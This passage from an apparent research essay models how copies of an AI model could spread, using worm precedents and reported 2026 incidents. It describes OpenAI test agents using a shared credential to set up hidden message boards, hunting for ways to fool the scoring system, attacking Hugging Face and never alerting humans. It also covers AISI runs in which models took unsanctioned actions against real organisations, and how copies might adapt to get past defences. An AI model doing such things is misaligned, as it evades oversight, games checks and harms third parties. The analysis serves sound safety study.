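The sources of dependence carry over most directly to copies of an AI model, which run on ordinary software and use ordinary credentials. Robinson (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, examined about 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among the packages they depend on. Only 1,515 reported vulnerabilities accounted for these cases. Machines that look different to their owners can thus share a flaw in a component that no owner chose directly, and copies searching for ways in would encounter the same flaw repeatedly.

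Shai-Hulud is probably the closest precedent for shared credentials, because access to one account led to others and the operator of a central service could intervene. However, it provides no evidence about how AI models would behave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls Shai-Hulud's second wave a conventional software worm and warns against treating it as evidence of an epidemic that spreads through AI models.

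AI copies would spread far more slowly than Slammer did. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, while a model with 27 billion parameters, such as the one in Palisade's longest replication chain, takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data, more than 100 million times the size of Slammer, takes over an hour on a connection of 100 megabits per second. New copies in Palisade's chain appeared about every 54 minutes. A population that doubled at that rate would grow from one copy to 10,000 in about 12 hours, compared with under two minutes for Slammer. A response within hours, like that of npm's defenders, would have been far too slow for Slammer but might be fast enough for such a population if defenders noticed it early.

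Scarce hardware reduces the speed and final size of an outbreak. Almost any vulnerable server could run Slammer, but a large model needs suitable graphics processors. If 1 in 100 of Slammer's victims had had them, the worm would have had about 750 targets, and a copy searching at the same speed would have found one every 20 minutes instead of every 12 seconds. These limits are weaker if a copy can start others through a cloud account or a service that already hosts the model, because no weights have to move and the limit is what the account allows.

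The measured values of $k$ shouldn't carry over either, since they depend on human bodies and habits. Copies of one model are more alike than people are, but their access may be less equal. One copy might have an administrator's credentials while a thousand others have none. A power grid has a fixed set of lines, and a failed line doesn't create new ones, so the variance ratios from the Texas blackout data don't apply to a branching population. But the method used on that data could measure which servers tend to be compromised together, if researchers recorded many attempts by copies on the same servers.

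The largest difference may be that AI copies can adapt. The Witty worm had an error that kept it from reaching 10% of addresses, and no copy could correct it. Shai-Hulud's human attackers took about two months to change its code between waves to get past new defences. AI copies that could make such changes themselves might keep spreading after a block that would have stopped every copy of a fixed program. Adaptation could weaken the dependence between copies if each found its own way around an obstacle, or strengthen it if one copy found a way and the others adopted it.

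## Incident reports: many instances of one model acting at once

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nearly all of them were copies of one unreleased research model. Unlike the copies of a computer worm, they could change their methods and share what worked.

OpenAI's staff launched these agents, and the agents did not copy themselves. The incident therefore shows how copies act together but not how they replicate, so it can't be used to estimate the mean spread $m$. It adds scale to the experimental evidence, because more than a thousand copies faced the same conditions for days and left records of what they did.

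OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### One server and one credential

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, which should have isolated it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from one internal server. Many workloads also shared a credential for this server by design.

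According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server in May. They needed only the shared credential to do this and did not have to break in. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen the message board a month earlier. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable, and the investigation that followed found the break-in.

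The volume of activity therefore helped expose it, as in the models where a larger cascade is easier to detect. But those models assume that revocation follows detection, and here eight days passed between the first alert and the shutdown.

On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads and switched to a fresh server, which erased the old messages. The message board was back within days, although in the theory of shared revocation such a step ends a cascade for good. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July some agents had found another way to leave messages on the new server. About five hours later, an agent unaware of this board set up a second one, which became the main channel.

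The two boards arose separately, five hours apart, which suggests a common cause. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to come up with the same idea. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board had been trained during the weeks when the old one existed, so training may have preserved the habit after the messages were gone. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If this explanation is right, revoking credentials and rebuilding servers did not change one of the most important things the copies shared, the model itself.

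### How the agents came to act together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in several batches. METR counted 53 that had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message, 76 within six hours, and about 1,200 by 13 July. Fitting exponential growth to the first three hours gives a doubling time of about half an hour, but fitting it to the next three gives almost six hours. The agents created no new agents, although the curve resembles the start of an epidemic. The early rise came from agents that were already running and discovered the board, and many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

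Many of the agents shared a problem before they found the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw can't be exploited in 30–40% of the tasks, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks.

They also shared a mistake. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring system would also check how they obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scoring system, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Adding more copies did not correct the mistake, because new arrivals could read the same paper and see the same conclusion on the board.

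On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board, where they were available to all the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while METR mentions two that worked.

The next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. To estimate roughly how correlated the agents were, suppose an observer checks two of them at the same moment, with equal chances that it is before or after the rise. If participation is 20% before and 90% after, the correlation $\rho$ between the two agents' participation is about 0.5. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. At this correlation, the number of them taking part has a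 standard deviation of about 187, compared with 11 for independent agents with the same average participation.

The value of 0.5 is based on a single find and depends on weighting the two periods equally. It still illustrates how a find could affect a replicating population. If each participating agent had started two further copies on average, the mean spread would have risen from 0.4 to 1.8 in less than a day. This is the mechanism in the models where copies pass on what they find.

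Contagion through the board only partly explains why the agents joined. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others. (The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.) Most of these agents therefore already had a reason to attack and got the means from the board. A few agents also directed many others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to one coordinator.

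In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and between three and six that considered it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the probability of no reports at all would have been about 1 in 500,000. Either the chance was much lower than 1% for every agent, or something they shared suppressed reporting in all of them. In a few cases the agent noted in its reasoning that it had no way to contact anyone outside, which would be a shared cause. The absence of reports can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that having more than a thousand copies did not guarantee even one warning.

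### Runs that ended together

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. They included every agent still running among the eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Agents from two batches that had started at different times stopped together, and the investigators found no discussion of budgets about to run out. They suspect an external process killed the runs but don't know what it was.

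Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but by then activity had fallen sharply. The attack might have gone much further if the runs had continued for another day. Its final size therefore depended heavily on an unexplained event that does not seem to have been a response to the attack.

Sharing a method could also make agents fail together. On 9 July, several agents tried the same risky experiment on their own sandboxes and then stopped posting. Seven agents' runs ended within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

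On 19 July, agents running a different internal model discovered key material that earlier agents had found and left on the package server. According to OpenAI, the later agents used it to regain administrator access. A defender counting only running copies would have thought the danger was falling between 12 and 19 July, although the key material was still on the server and could be used to restore access.

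OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and stopped the ExploitGym tests. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. A developer can stop every copy at once in this way only while all the copies run on its own machines.

### Whom the investigators counted

The figure of more than 90% applies to agents already on the board. OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so the data contain almost nothing about those that never found it. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents joined the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Some of the rest may have had solvable tasks, short runs or no reason to explore the package server. Without their transcripts, nobody can tell how much of the joint behaviour came from the model and how much from the conditions that led particular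 agents to the board.

The investigators list several other limits. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. METR warns that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, which would also exaggerate the dependence between them. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text says so.

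The research model was also unusual. OpenAI says it trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Copies of a model without this training might find a message board and ignore it. GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

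If the 19 actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, the expected number of affected runs would be

$$122\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{122}\right)^{19}\right] \approx 17.7.$$

The chance of ten or fewer would be about 1 in 18 million. But the models clearly differed. Mythos 5 had only 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. The other five models had 44 runs and took no unsanctioned actions. The table keeps each model's number of actions fixed and spreads those actions independently over that model's runs.

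| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs affected if actions were independent | Runs actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 14.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 16.1 | 10 |

Allowing for the difference between models lowers the expected number from 17.7 to 16.1, which explains only about a fifth of the gap. The rest comes from runs that contained several actions. For Mythos 5 alone, the chance that 17 independent actions would fall in nine or fewer of its 43 runs is about 1 in 2,800.

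This clustering resembles the bursts discussed earlier. A negative binomial distribution with $k$ of about 0.25 would leave the same share of Mythos 5's runs unaffected. That is as uneven as the estimated spread of SARS and COVID-19, but the actions were not new copies, so the value does not directly measure replication. It also depends on how AISI divided a long sequence of behaviour into separate actions. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows one sequence lasting about 34.5 hours. The sequence includes an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, emails to its maintainers and the use of a false identity to vouch for the code. Counting all of this as one action would remove much of the clustering.

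Several actions within one run show only that a single agent persisted, so the number of affected runs is a better measure of whether different agents' behavior is correlated. It was 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 for the others. These differences give a correlation of about 0.12 between two runs of the same model. If one model were picked at random, weighted by its share of the tests, and run 100 times, about 8 runs would be affected on average, with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 3 if all models had the same rate. An operator who tests a mixture of models and then deploys only one could therefore be badly wrong about how many copies will misbehave.

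Runs of the same model also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. But Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread over nine runs, so no run can contain more than nine of them. Either this line of activity continued across several runs, or it accounts for at most nine of the 19 cases. If it continued across runs, the activity did not start independently in all nine.

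A mistake in the test prompt may also have affected several runs. In some, it led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. A table listing the prompt and the number of actions for each run would show how much the mistake contributed.

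### Incidents that nobody reports

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists an article whose headline puts the number of companies Claude hacked at three. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. If the same misconfiguration allowed all three reported Claude breaches, they provide little more information about how often such failures happen than one breach would, although they show how many victims one mistake can have.

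Even combined, these disclosures don't show how often such incidents happen, because the companies have not published how many comparable tests ended without one. They also don't show how the sizes of incidents are distributed. OpenAI's agents used at least three message boards between May and July, but METR counted the participants on only one of them. That leaves a single observation of about 1,200 agents for estimating the tail, and OpenAI's launch schedule partly determined that number.

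Large incidents are also more likely to become known. Suppose each copy has the same small chance of attracting attention, so that the chance of noticing a cascade is proportional to its size. In the running example of independent copies, the average noticed cascade has 100 copies, while the average cascade has 10. If the true tail is a power law with an exponent of 2.2, as in the earlier example of changing conditions, the tail of noticed cascades has an exponent of 1.2. Cascades ten times as large are then 160 times rarer in reality but only 16 times rarer among those noticed. An analyst who relied on incident reports would therefore find a much heavier tail than the true one.

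To correct for this, the analyst would need to know how likely an incident of each size is to be detected. Unusual traffic leaving one test system alerted AISI, whose staff then searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour. Searching tests that raised no alarm would show how many incidents the alarms miss and how large those incidents are.
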